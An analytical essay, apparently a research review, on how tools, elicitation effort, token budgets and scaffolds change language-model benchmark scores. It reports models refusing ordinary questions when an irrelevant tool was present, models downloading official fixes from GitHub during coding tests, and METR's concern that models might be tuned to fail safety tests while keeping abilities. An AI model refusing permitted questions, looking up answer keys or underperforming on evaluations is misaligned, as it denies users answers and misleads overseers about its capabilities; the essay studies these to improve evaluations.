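Why don't the calculator's results make up for the cost? Zhang and colleagues answer with an *overlap ratio*. They first collect the cases in which the tool's results seem to have helped, meaning that the model was right with the working tool and wrong with the dummy. The overlap ratio is the share of these cases that the model also got right by chain of thought:

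Overlap = (cases helped by the tool and solved by chain of thought) / (all cases helped by the tool)

On the arithmetic problems, the calculator helped Qwen3-4B in 673 of 2,500 cases, but the model had solved 603 of those (89.6%) without it, so it needed the calculator in only 70. The share already solved without the calculator was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. On HotpotQA, the share solved without the tool was 88.0% for Qwen3-4B, 67.2% for Qwen3-32B and 56.1% for GPT-4.1-mini.

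These ratios should be compared with the model's overall accuracy without tools. GPT-4.1-mini solved 91% of all the arithmetic cases by chain of thought, so a random selection of cases would have an overlap of about 91%, not far from the 95.4% reported. The HotpotQA result is more informative. Without tools, GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 87% of all the questions but only 56% of those the tools helped with, so the tools helped mostly where the model was weak. This result comes from only 57 cases, some of which are versions of the same question.

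A calculator was unlikely to help much on GSM8K, since all three models solve at least 85% of the problems without one. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The result is compatible with Lin and Xu's theorem, which requires only that tools be essential for some problems.

Models also call tools when they don't need them. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) judged whether a model needed a tool by how well it did without one. By this standard, four models wrongly called or skipped a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones, depending on the model. This was partly because the models didn't always act on their own assessment of whether they needed the tool.

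Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tried to measure how much accuracy models lose through unnecessary tool calls. They counted a GSM8K problem as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools. With a Python interpreter available, GPT-5.2's accuracy on its easy problems fell from 99.28% to 95.01%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 97.97% to 86.48%. Both models improved on the hard problems, Gemini 3 Pro from 11.91% to 62.86%.

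Some of this pattern would appear even if the tool did nothing. A problem can land in the easy group partly because the model got lucky on the first eight attempts, and that luck won't fully repeat. Likewise, models will tend to do better on the hard group the second time. Combining the two groups removes this effect. GPT-5.2 then falls from about 95% to 92% and Gemini 3 Pro from 85% to 83%, so the tool still lowers scores, but by much less than in the easy group alone.

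Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only about 36% of the problems without tools, while a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 77%. Haiku is unlikely to be that much worse at grade-school arithmetic, so something in the set-up, such as how it read the models' answers, probably went wrong for some models.

A training experiment gives better evidence that many tool calls are unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reach the right answer with few calls. Its tool use fell by 82.8% and its accuracy rose by 3%. They attribute unnecessary calls partly to reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer and so doesn't penalize them. During such training, the number of rounds of tool calls rose by as much as 65%.

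### When the tool is wrong

A calculator returns the right result for the calculation it receives, but other tools can return false or irrelevant information. A model may use that information even when it would have given a better answer without the tool.

Mioduski (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants*, asked OpenAI models to locate 43 pieces of land from descriptions written around 1700, which mention creeks, swamps, paths and neighbors' property. In one condition, the model gave coordinates directly. In the other, it could look up the coordinates of place names with Google's geocoder and average several points.

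| Model | Mean error, no tools | Mean error, tools | Median error, no tools | Median error, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 28.5 km | 37.2 km | 25.4 km | 34.2 km |
| o4-mini | 41.6 km | 37.6 km | 27.4 km | 33.6 km |

GPT-4.1 did worse with the tools on both measures. o4-mini's average error fell slightly but its median error rose, which suggests the tools prevented some very bad guesses but made its typical answer worse.

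The geocoder is built for modern place names, and many places in these descriptions have disappeared or changed names. An older place-name program in the same study matched "St. Paul's Parish" to a modern town about 400 km from the right area. Mioduski found that if a model's first lookup returned a wrong location, the model often averaged it with other bad ones, which kept the error in its answer. Without the geocoder, the model relied on what it had learned about the region as a whole, and its answer was often closer.

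The result for GPT-4.1 is suggestive at best because it rests on only 43 grants. The 95% confidence intervals for its mean error overlap, running from 22.7 to 35.1 km without tools and from 30.1 to 45.0 km with them. Comparing the errors grant by grant would be a more sensitive test. The tools also may not account for the whole change, because the prompt used with them added an instruction to search in several rounds.

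### Refusing to answer what the tool doesn't cover

A tool can lower a score even if the model never calls it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 500 easy questions in ten subjects. Each question came with a tool from the same subject that couldn't answer it. For example, a model with a tool for looking up the current weather might be asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

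Without a tool, six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly between them. With the irrelevant tool, they answered 63.5%. The average hides a sharp split between the models:

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, irrelevant tool | Trials in which it called the tool | Correct, tool plus added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
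| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Four models lost 34 to 76 points, and two lost almost none. General ability doesn't explain the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers and the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B kept nearly all of its own.

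Llama 3.3 usually called the useless tool, so needless calls probably explain much of its loss. Flash-Lite rarely called it, but seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. It correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. The loss was often largest when the tool's purpose was closest to the question. With a tool for definite integrals, the median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals.

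Some benchmarks test whether a model avoids calling irrelevant tools. Flash-Lite would score about 92% on such a test while failing to answer three-quarters of the questions.

Paturi and colleagues tried to correct the misunderstanding by adding a short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer. This recovered most of the lost answers (last column of the table), but it also made GPT-OSS 20B less likely to call the tool when it was needed. On a separate set of questions that required the tool, the model's call rate fell from 94.4% to 72.4%. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) similarly found that tools make comparisons between models more sensitive to prompt wording.

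Each question ran only once per condition, and the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is from the same model family as three of the models tested. These weaknesses could explain differences of a few points, such as Grok's, but they can't plausibly explain a drop of 76 points.

### Newer models

By mid-2026 the leading models were gaining from tools overall, at least on hard questions. R&D World (2026) collected the developers' own scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. With tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 41.4% to 52.2%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from 49.8% to 57.9%, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 from 59.0% to 64.5%. The model that did best without tools gained the least from them, as one would expect if tools add less to a stronger model.

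These gains may not come from tools alone. In the run with tools, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could also work through up to 3 million tokens by repeatedly condensing its context, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's results for that model. The larger token allowance could hide a loss like the one Zhang and colleagues measured.

On the geochemistry questions in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, access to a simulator also raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, by 37.5 to 41.5 points over their best without it. Each model got between 10 and 19 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, but the simulator may not have caused these losses. The questions have four options and the models' first scores were not far above chance, so many of the earlier correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Opus did not do noticeably worse on the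 questions it had previously got right, failing 16.7% of them and 16.5% of all the questions. The 43.6% given earlier for GPT-5.2 is likewise no higher than its failure rate on all the questions, 46%.

Gemini 3 Flash's overall score fell from 40.5% to 23.5%. It had at most 24 steps per question and used them up navigating an index of the simulator's output, often without giving an answer. When a different scaffold put the output directly into its context, it scored 47.0%, so the drop came from how the first scaffold presented the results.

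In the most recent study, from November 2026, Pan and colleagues tested models on questions about images. Search and code tools raised Qwen3.5-397B's average score from 57.8% to 60.1% over 11,572 questions, but its answers to 9.7% of the questions went from right to wrong. Some of those answers would have changed on any second run, so tools caused only part of the 9.7%. Kimi-K2.5, another large model, scored 75.9% without tools and 75.7% with them on a set of illustrated exam questions. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* also found that agents with their tools switched off often did about as well as agents that could use them.

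Pan and colleagues noticed that Qwen3.5-397B wrote 60% to 90% less reasoning per turn when it had tools. They suspected that it was relying on search results and making too little use of the image. So they let it pause at any point to re-examine the image without tools, using what it had found so far. This raised its average score to 64.7%, a larger gain than the tools had produced.

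## Whether tool access reveals ability or adds it

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test without tools and 60% with a code interpreter. The extra 20 points could come about in three ways.

- *Hidden ability.* The model could already solve these problems, but the plain test didn't bring it out. Writing a program might make the model work more methodically, for instance, even if running the program adds nothing.
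- *The tool's work.* The model just passed the problem on. Anyone who can type two numbers into a calculator can get their product.
- *Joint ability.* Neither could do it alone. A code interpreter can't solve a Sudoku until someone writes the program, and a model that can write the program may still be unable to carry it out by hand.

All three can be true of the same score, because each applies to particular problems. Different observations would favor each of them:

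| Explanation | What would favor it |
|---|---|
| Hidden ability | The model solves the same problems without the tool when it has a better prompt, more tokens or more tries. The gain remains when the tool returns nothing useful. |
| The tool's work | A much weaker model gains as much from the same tool. |
| Joint ability | The model fails without the tool even after many tries, and a weaker model fails with it. |

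In Koplow and colleagues' bit-row task, running the program was clearly essential for the small models. Most benchmarks mix different kinds of problems, so the total score can't show whether tool access reveals ability or adds it.

### Comparing solved sets

A *solved set* is the particular problems a model gets right under one condition. Comparing two solved sets splits a change in score into two parts:

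score with tools − score without tools = share newly solved − share newly failed

A model that scores 20 points higher with tools may have gained 25 points on some problems and lost 5 on others. A model's score may also stay the same even though it solves quite different problems with tools than without them.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?*, by Jiawei Guo and colleagues, applies this method to two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. Both answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. In one example, an agent asked what a glove in a photo is made of writes a program that only displays the photo again, and then answers. A model with no tools answers correctly on its first attempt.

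The study covers 15 benchmarks of photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics, under three conditions:

- *Tool-enabled.* The agent runs as its developers released it.
- *Tool-free.* The same agent runs with a prompt that forbids code and asks for reasoning in text.
- *Text-only.* A separate model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, answers without tools. Its training questions came from the same collection as DeepEyesV2's, but a larger model had rewritten the worked solutions to remove the tool calls.

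Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools enabled, 93.2% were also solvable in at least one of the two conditions without tools. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%.

These percentages count a problem as solvable without tools if either of two different models gets it right. When only the tool-free agent is counted, the overlap falls to about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme. Thyme also called its tool on only 804 problems, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2. Since Thyme solved about 16,900 problems with tools enabled, it solved at least 95% of them without calling a tool. Its 96.0% is therefore very weak evidence of what tools contribute.

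DeepEyesV2 is the more informative case. On the problems where it called a tool, Guo and colleagues compared its answers with those of the tool-free agent:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Right both ways | 52.3% |
| Wrong both ways | 29.0% |
| Wrong without tools, right with them | 9.3% |
| Right without tools, wrong with them | 9.4% |

The tool appears to have corrected almost exactly as many answers as it spoiled, but running a model twice under identical conditions can produce the same pattern. For example, if a model always solves 600 of 1,000 problems, never solves 200, and solves the other 200 half the time, each run will solve about 700. Between two runs, about 50 answers will change from wrong to right and about 50 from right to wrong, so the second run will solve only about 93% of the problems that the first solved. When Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluations, the overall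 scores moved by at most 1.3 points, but this doesn't show how many individual answers changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Chance can't fully explain this, though, because tools changed the score on some benchmarks by much more than 1.3 points. Forbidding tools lowered DeepEyesV2's score from 41.5% to 33.1% on TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning, and from 88.1% to 83.3% on ChartQA, a test of reading charts. But it raised the score from 37.8% to 43.1% on WeMath, a mathematics test. So the rates are nearly equal partly because tools help on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

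Thyme's results on the few mathematics problems where it called tools also point the other way. Out of 123 such problems, tools repaired about 27 answers and spoiled about 4. The sample is small, but random variation between runs should repair and spoil roughly equal numbers of answers. Thyme may be better at telling when a tool would help with a calculation than with a photograph.

These are small models, and many of the tasks may not need a tool. On a test of reading text in images, only 0.7% of DeepEyesV2's successes with tools were out of reach in both conditions without tools, compared with 25.7% on MathVision, a set of harder mathematics problems. Overlap also tends to be high wherever the model does well without tools, a problem that affects the overlap ratio for calculators too. I expect that a stronger model, tested on problems that need long computation, would have many more successes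 that depend on tools, but this study isn't enough to confirm that.

### The call and its result

A tool call could help through the message the model writes or the result that comes back. Guo and colleagues separated the two with two ablations. In the *format-only* condition, they kept the tool call from the agent's finished work, including all the code, but replaced the result with an empty placeholder and had the agent give a final answer. In the *result-only* condition, they removed the call and kept the result.

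If the format alone preserves the gain, that favors hidden ability, since no outside information has arrived. DeepEyesV2's scores on four benchmarks were as follows:

| Benchmark | Full tool use | Format only | Result only | Tool-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeBench | 41.5% | 39.0% | 34.1% | 33.1% |
| ChartQA | 88.1% | 87.1% | 80.2% | 83.3% |
| MathVerse | 52.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
| DynaMath | 57.6% | 57.5% | 48.4% | 57.9% |

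On ChartQA, the tool-use format alone preserved nearly four of the five points that full tool use gained over no tools. The agent may benefit from planning in code, or it may just do better when it follows the pattern it learned in training. On MathVerse, the format alone preserved none of the gain, so the tool's results seem to have mattered there.

The result-only scores are harder to interpret because on three of these benchmarks they are lower than the scores with no tools at all. A correct measurement shouldn't make a chart harder to read, so the scores are probably lower because the agent wasn't trained on results without a preceding call. Like the dummy calculator that Zhang and colleagues used, the ablation adds a difficulty of its own. It shows that DeepEyesV2 depends on the format, but it doesn't give a fair estimate of how much the results help.

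### Does training with a tool teach tool use?

Developers often train a model to use a tool and then credit the tool for the higher score. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested this explanation with a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL, which had some. At 21 points during training, they tested each model with and without the tool.

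They also divided the effect of having the tool into four terms:

score with tool − score without = call gain + no-call gain − call harm − no-call harm

Call gain is the share of all problems that the model fails without the tool but gets right after calling it. No-call gain is the share that it fails without the tool but gets right when the tool is available, even though it never calls it. The two harms are the shares that it solves without the tool but gets wrong when the tool is available, either after calling it or without calling it. The no-call terms matter because, as the weather-tool experiment showed, an available tool can change answers even when the model doesn't call it.

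Over 70% of the change during training also appeared when the models had no tool. This figure adds up the size of the changes throughout training, so it isn't the share of the final gain. Ma and colleagues also made a more direct check by running the same training with no tool, and the final scores without tools were almost identical. Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it, while Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%. Most of the improvement was in looking at images and reasoning about them. The models mainly learned to make fewer mistakes with the tool.

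The tool still helped a model that could already use it. Before this training, access to the tool raised Qwen3-VL's score from 53.0% to 61.2% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL's from 48.4% to 42.2%.

The size of such a gain depends on which no-tool baseline is used. When Ma and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL the tool's description but forbade it to use the tool, its score fell to 40.0%. Measured from that score, the tool would seem to add 21 points instead of 8, but most of the 21 points would be recovery from the drop that the prohibition caused.

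The researchers also looked at problems that the trained Qwen2.5-VL still failed with and without access to the tool. The model hadn't called the tool in 271 of the 370 cases. The researchers sampled 100 of those 271 and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. When it did call the tool, it often cropped the wrong part of the image. A model that learned when to use the tool and where to crop might solve many of these problems, so the failures don't show that the tool has nothing to add.

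### Elicitation in safety testing

Someone testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack has less reason to care whether the ability comes from the model or its tools. If a model fails without a command line but succeeds with one, an attacker can supply the command line. Testing the model without one could therefore lead to the serious error of judging it harmless when it isn't.

METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI models, gave three reasons for measuring what a model could do after some further improvement. The developer's staff, or someone who steals the model, might modify it. Some of its many users will find better prompts and tools than the evaluators did. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tests while leaving most of the ability in place.

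Its guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that works on almost any task. Examples are a broken tool, instructions that the software cut short, and a model that wrongly believes it can't use the internet. Evaluators may fix the problem and rerun the task, or even count the run as a success.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce these on practice tasks but must count any that remain in the final test.
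- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on one kind of task and may hurt on another. Evaluators may treat them as spurious, or work on them in practice and count what is left.

METR classes the same mental arithmetic error as a real failure when the model has no alternative, but as a tradeoff when it could have written code. METR described these categories as informed guesses and hadn't tested them.

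The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since standardized its elicitation experiments. Under its protocol, researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They look for glaring failures and fix them, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. They also report methods that failed so that colleagues don't repeat them.

To keep tuning separate from the final score, NAAIMES recommends using two to five items to explore the model's behavior, 70% to 80% to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

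How hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on which users they are worried about. AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and how much computing they can afford. Developers don't always account for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy 50% on this point. The policy listed prompting, further training and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but didn't show that these matched the efforts of a likely attacker.

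### How large is the elicitation gap?

An older result shows how much the set-up can matter. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems. The model solved about 33% with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it, an elicitation gap of about 29 points.

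The simple scaffold already gave the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, so access to tools doesn't explain this gap. The best scaffolds generally allowed more computation and more freedom to act. Many also had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model's hidden ability, and some may come from the knowledge of the people who designed the scaffold for this benchmark.

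Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 54% of the software engineering tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8%, according to *Frontier Lag*. The two forecasts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, were much closer, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench. A small elicitation gap may therefore just mean that few people have looked for a better set-up.

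Newer models can also perform well below their best. In a set of optimization tasks from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions for generating poems that would please a hidden judge, and could request only a limited number of ratings. Its score roughly doubled when the prompt included a statement that near-perfect results were possible and advice to keep trying different ideas, and when a fresh copy of the model regularly took over the work. Telling GPT-5.5 only that the task was learnable raised its score from 0.133 to 0.412. None of these changes revealed what the judge liked, so the gains are good evidence of hidden ability. But the models learned from the prompt that a solution existed, which people working on a real unsolved problem don't know.

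Forcing the agent to continue was less effective. When the scaffold didn't let the agent finish until it had used 95% of its ratings, the agent used many of them to re-rate old attempts.

A larger token budget can have a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens, and the newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a leading model can complete cybersecurity tasks with an 80% success rate when they would take a human about 2 hours if the model has 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours if it has 50 million. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

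This was not much of a problem until recently because, according to AISI, many models soon stopped improving, so extra budget mostly raised the cost. Extra budget still doesn't help on every task. On a set of difficult medical questions, all the models leveled off within the usual budget.

Some of these tests also told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. McFadyen and colleagues found that this mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a set of software problems. Whether such feedback counts as elicitation depends on whether it would be available in the real task. A programmer can often run tests to check an answer, but someone asking a new scientific question usually has nobody to mark the answer.

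Several small shortfalls in a test's set-up can combine into a large one. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of nine aspects of a test, such as tools, prompting and scaffold, each of which brings out 90% of what the model could do. If the losses are independent, the test shows only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the model's capability. Real losses are probably not independent, since a good scaffold can make up for a poor prompt, so the 39% figure is only illustrative.

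### Should a test score the model or the system?

One position is that a capability score should describe the model alone. Scoring it this way makes it easier to tell what a new model has improved, and keeps a better search engine from being mistaken for better reasoning. It also shows what the model can still do when a tool fails or isn't available. Harding and Sharadin prefer to count only the core network as the model, which fits this view.

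Testing a model without tools isn't a neutral condition, because developers now train many models to work with tools, and those models have had little training without them. Qwen3-VL scored both 53.0% and 40.0% without using the tool, and the prompt caused the 13-point difference.

The other position is that evaluators should score the system people will use. A patient or a software company benefits from a correct answer whether it came from the model's weights or from a search, and the victim of a cyberattack suffers the same harm either way. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, went further and planned a pilot program of AI tests to study models and people together. NAAIMES likewise recommends test conditions as close to actual use as is practical.

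A system score applies to only one combination of parts, any of which could soon be replaced, and it can be unclear from the score which part produced the result. For decisions about risk, I think the system is still the right thing to test, with the best tools a likely attacker could obtain. A claim that one model reasons better than another requires at least a score with and without tools for each model and a comparison of the sets of tasks solved.

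The choice is especially difficult for web search. People use models with search, so a realistic test should allow it, but models sometimes find the benchmark's answers online. NAAIMES advises turning off internet access where the test doesn't need it, which stops models from looking up the answers but also changes the system being tested. Evaluators can keep search available if they use newly generated problems, as Srivastava and colleagues did.

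## How the software around the model changes the score

The best public scaffold nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that the software around a model can matter about as much as the model. Results from 2026 are mixed on whether this is still true. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 percentage points on questions that need web research. In several comparisons on coding tasks, scores differed by only a few points, although some scaffolds used far more tokens than others.

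### What a scaffold controls

A scaffold, the software around the model, controls which tools the model has, whether it must plan before acting, what stays in its context, and when the run ends. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, also lists written guides for particular jobs, calls to other models, and rules for choosing among several answers as scaffold features. Most comparisons swap one complete scaffold for another, so they can't show which of these features changed the score.

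Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one simple scaffold and changed its parts separately. They ran four open models on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Models that were good with the command line did well with it alone and cost less to run that way. Models that were worse with it solved more tasks when they also had ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files. Keeping a written plan also helped the weaker models, because they kept working long enough to attempt a fix. The stronger models solved about as many tasks with a plan as without one, but spent less on repeated checks.

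Long tasks can produce more text than fits in a model's context. A scaffold can then stop the run or trim the text, either by shortening old tool results or by having the model summarize its earlier work. Fan and colleagues found that trimming mattered most when the context was small, mainly because it kept runs from ending early. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a context of only 20,480 tokens. The number solved rose from 43 to 72 with a scaffold that shortened old tool results. That scaffold also intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled, so trimming may not explain the whole gain. Many current models have at least about ten times as much context, so they would run out of room less often.

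How a grader treats runs that hit the time limit can change a comparison. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) stopped each coding run after 20 minutes and tested whatever code the model had written by then. Of the 81 runs that reached the limit, 22 passed. Claude Opus 4.8 reached it in 32 of 160 runs with a scaffold called deepagents, and 11 of those 32 passed. With Anthropic's scaffold, it reached the limit only once. Arjmandi had originally planned to count every timeout as a failure, which would have lowered the deepagents score from 50% to 43% and turned a near-tie into a lead of almost 6 points for Anthropic's scaffold.

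A limit on response length can also affect the score. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, with an open-source scaffold called OpenCode. When the limit cut off a response, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, 34 OpenCode runs ended this way and 33 of them failed. After Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This is consistent with the cutoffs causing some of the failures, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

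### A 28-point gap on research questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and Starace used the two easier of the three difficulty levels. Each model answered every question three times with each of three scaffolds:

- *ReAct* alternates between reasoning and using tools.
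- *Planner-actor-rater* gives the same model three roles: dividing up the task, carrying out the parts, and reviewing progress.
- *Planner-then-executor* has the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. It excludes runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

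| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

At Level 2, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but rejected this because the three Claude models fit the prediction only at Level 1. The easier Level 1 questions may hide the dependence, since Opus already scored 83% on them with ReAct, which left a better scaffold less room to help. However, GPT-5.5 had small gaps between scaffolds at both levels, so not all strong models are sensitive to the scaffold. Even three identical scaffolds would show some gap between best and worst by chance, so gaps of 3 to 6 points are weak evidence that the scaffold matters.

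The 28-point gap is a poor measure of how much planning helps, because the tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Both planning scaffolds helped Opus by almost the same amount, so the difference in tools could explain most of the gap. Comparing the planning scaffolds with each other is fairer, since they had identical tools, and some of the differences are still large. Gemini scored 86.0% at Level 2 with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater.

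Unfinished runs add more uncertainty. Of 6,255 planned runs, 348 never finished, including about a fifth of Opus's Level 2 runs with the two planning scaffolds. Counting unfinished runs as wrong answers shrinks Opus's gap from 28 points to 14. Opus would probably have answered some of those questions correctly, so the true gap is likely between the two figures.

Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs. A scaffold that requires a written plan might then supply a step that the model would normally take by itself. Liu and Han found a hint of this on 45 hard coding tasks. With reasoning turned off, one Qwen model's score fell by 11 points with a minimal scaffold but rose by 2 to 3 points with two more elaborate ones.

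### Smaller gaps in coding

Results on coding tasks are mixed, but most recent differences are smaller. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. It describes the effect as especially large for weaker models.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models on 50 command-line tasks with three open-source scaffolds. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks with Goose and 50% with both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% with Goose and 46% with each of the others. Scaffolds with similar scores can fail in different ways. Vats and Golev classified 14 out of 100 OpenHands runs as ending with a plausible but wrong solution, and none of the runs with the other two scaffolds.

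Arjmandi compared AI companies' own scaffolds with deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from many companies. The 80 tasks came from private software projects and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% with Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% with deepagents, a difference of −1.25 points (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% with OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% with deepagents, a difference of +1.25 points (95% confidence interval −4.4 to +6.9). These intervals are wide enough that either scaffold could actually be several points better.

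The near-tie for Opus may also be an average of two opposite effects. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks in existing software projects but 23.7 points ahead on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. If it is real, the overall result depends on the mix of tasks. With equal numbers of each kind, Anthropic's scaffold would have led by about 7 points.

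Liu and Han ran the largest of these comparisons, with seven models and three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. The instructions and tool descriptions that accompany every step take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Yet on 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the average difference in score between these two scaffolds across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

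The differences were larger for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on 45 of the hardest tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set. Someone who tested only one of these models could easily choose the wrong scaffold for the other.

### Why the results differ

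| Comparison | Tasks | Difference between scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Starace | Web research and files | 3 to 28 points |
| Epoch AI | Software problems | Up to 11% and 15% |
| Vats and Golev | Command-line tasks | 0 to 8 points |
| Arjmandi | Software and contest problems | 1.25 points, in opposite directions |
| Liu and Han | Software problems | Mostly within 5 points, up to 14 |

The type of task probably explains part of the disagreement. A command line is enough for most coding work, and all the coding scaffolds provide one or something similar. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, the number of hard tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. A scaffold can help or hinder web research in more ways, because a browser and a search engine can return quite different material.

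Tool differences can also make a scaffold's design look better or worse than it is. Liu and Han cite another comparison in which five scaffolds differed by 27.4 points with the same model. One of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so the spread partly reflected how well the researchers had connected each scaffold. The connection to the model can also change the score. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one.

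Internet access can make scores even more misleading. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the software. They discarded those runs and blocked the internet. If only one scaffold in a comparison had web access, it could score much higher without helping the model write better code.

Newer models may need less help from a scaffold when coding. On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold changed the score by about 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to 11% for GPT-5, but only about 2 points for Claude Opus 5.5. However, Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of Liu and Han's larger task set, which left little room for a scaffold to change its score. Qwen3.8-27B, also a recent model, still had a 9-point gap.

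A model may also do better with the scaffold it trained on. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's runs lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Opus 5.5 showed no such advantage on the 45 hard tasks, solving 36 or 37 with Anthropic's own Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

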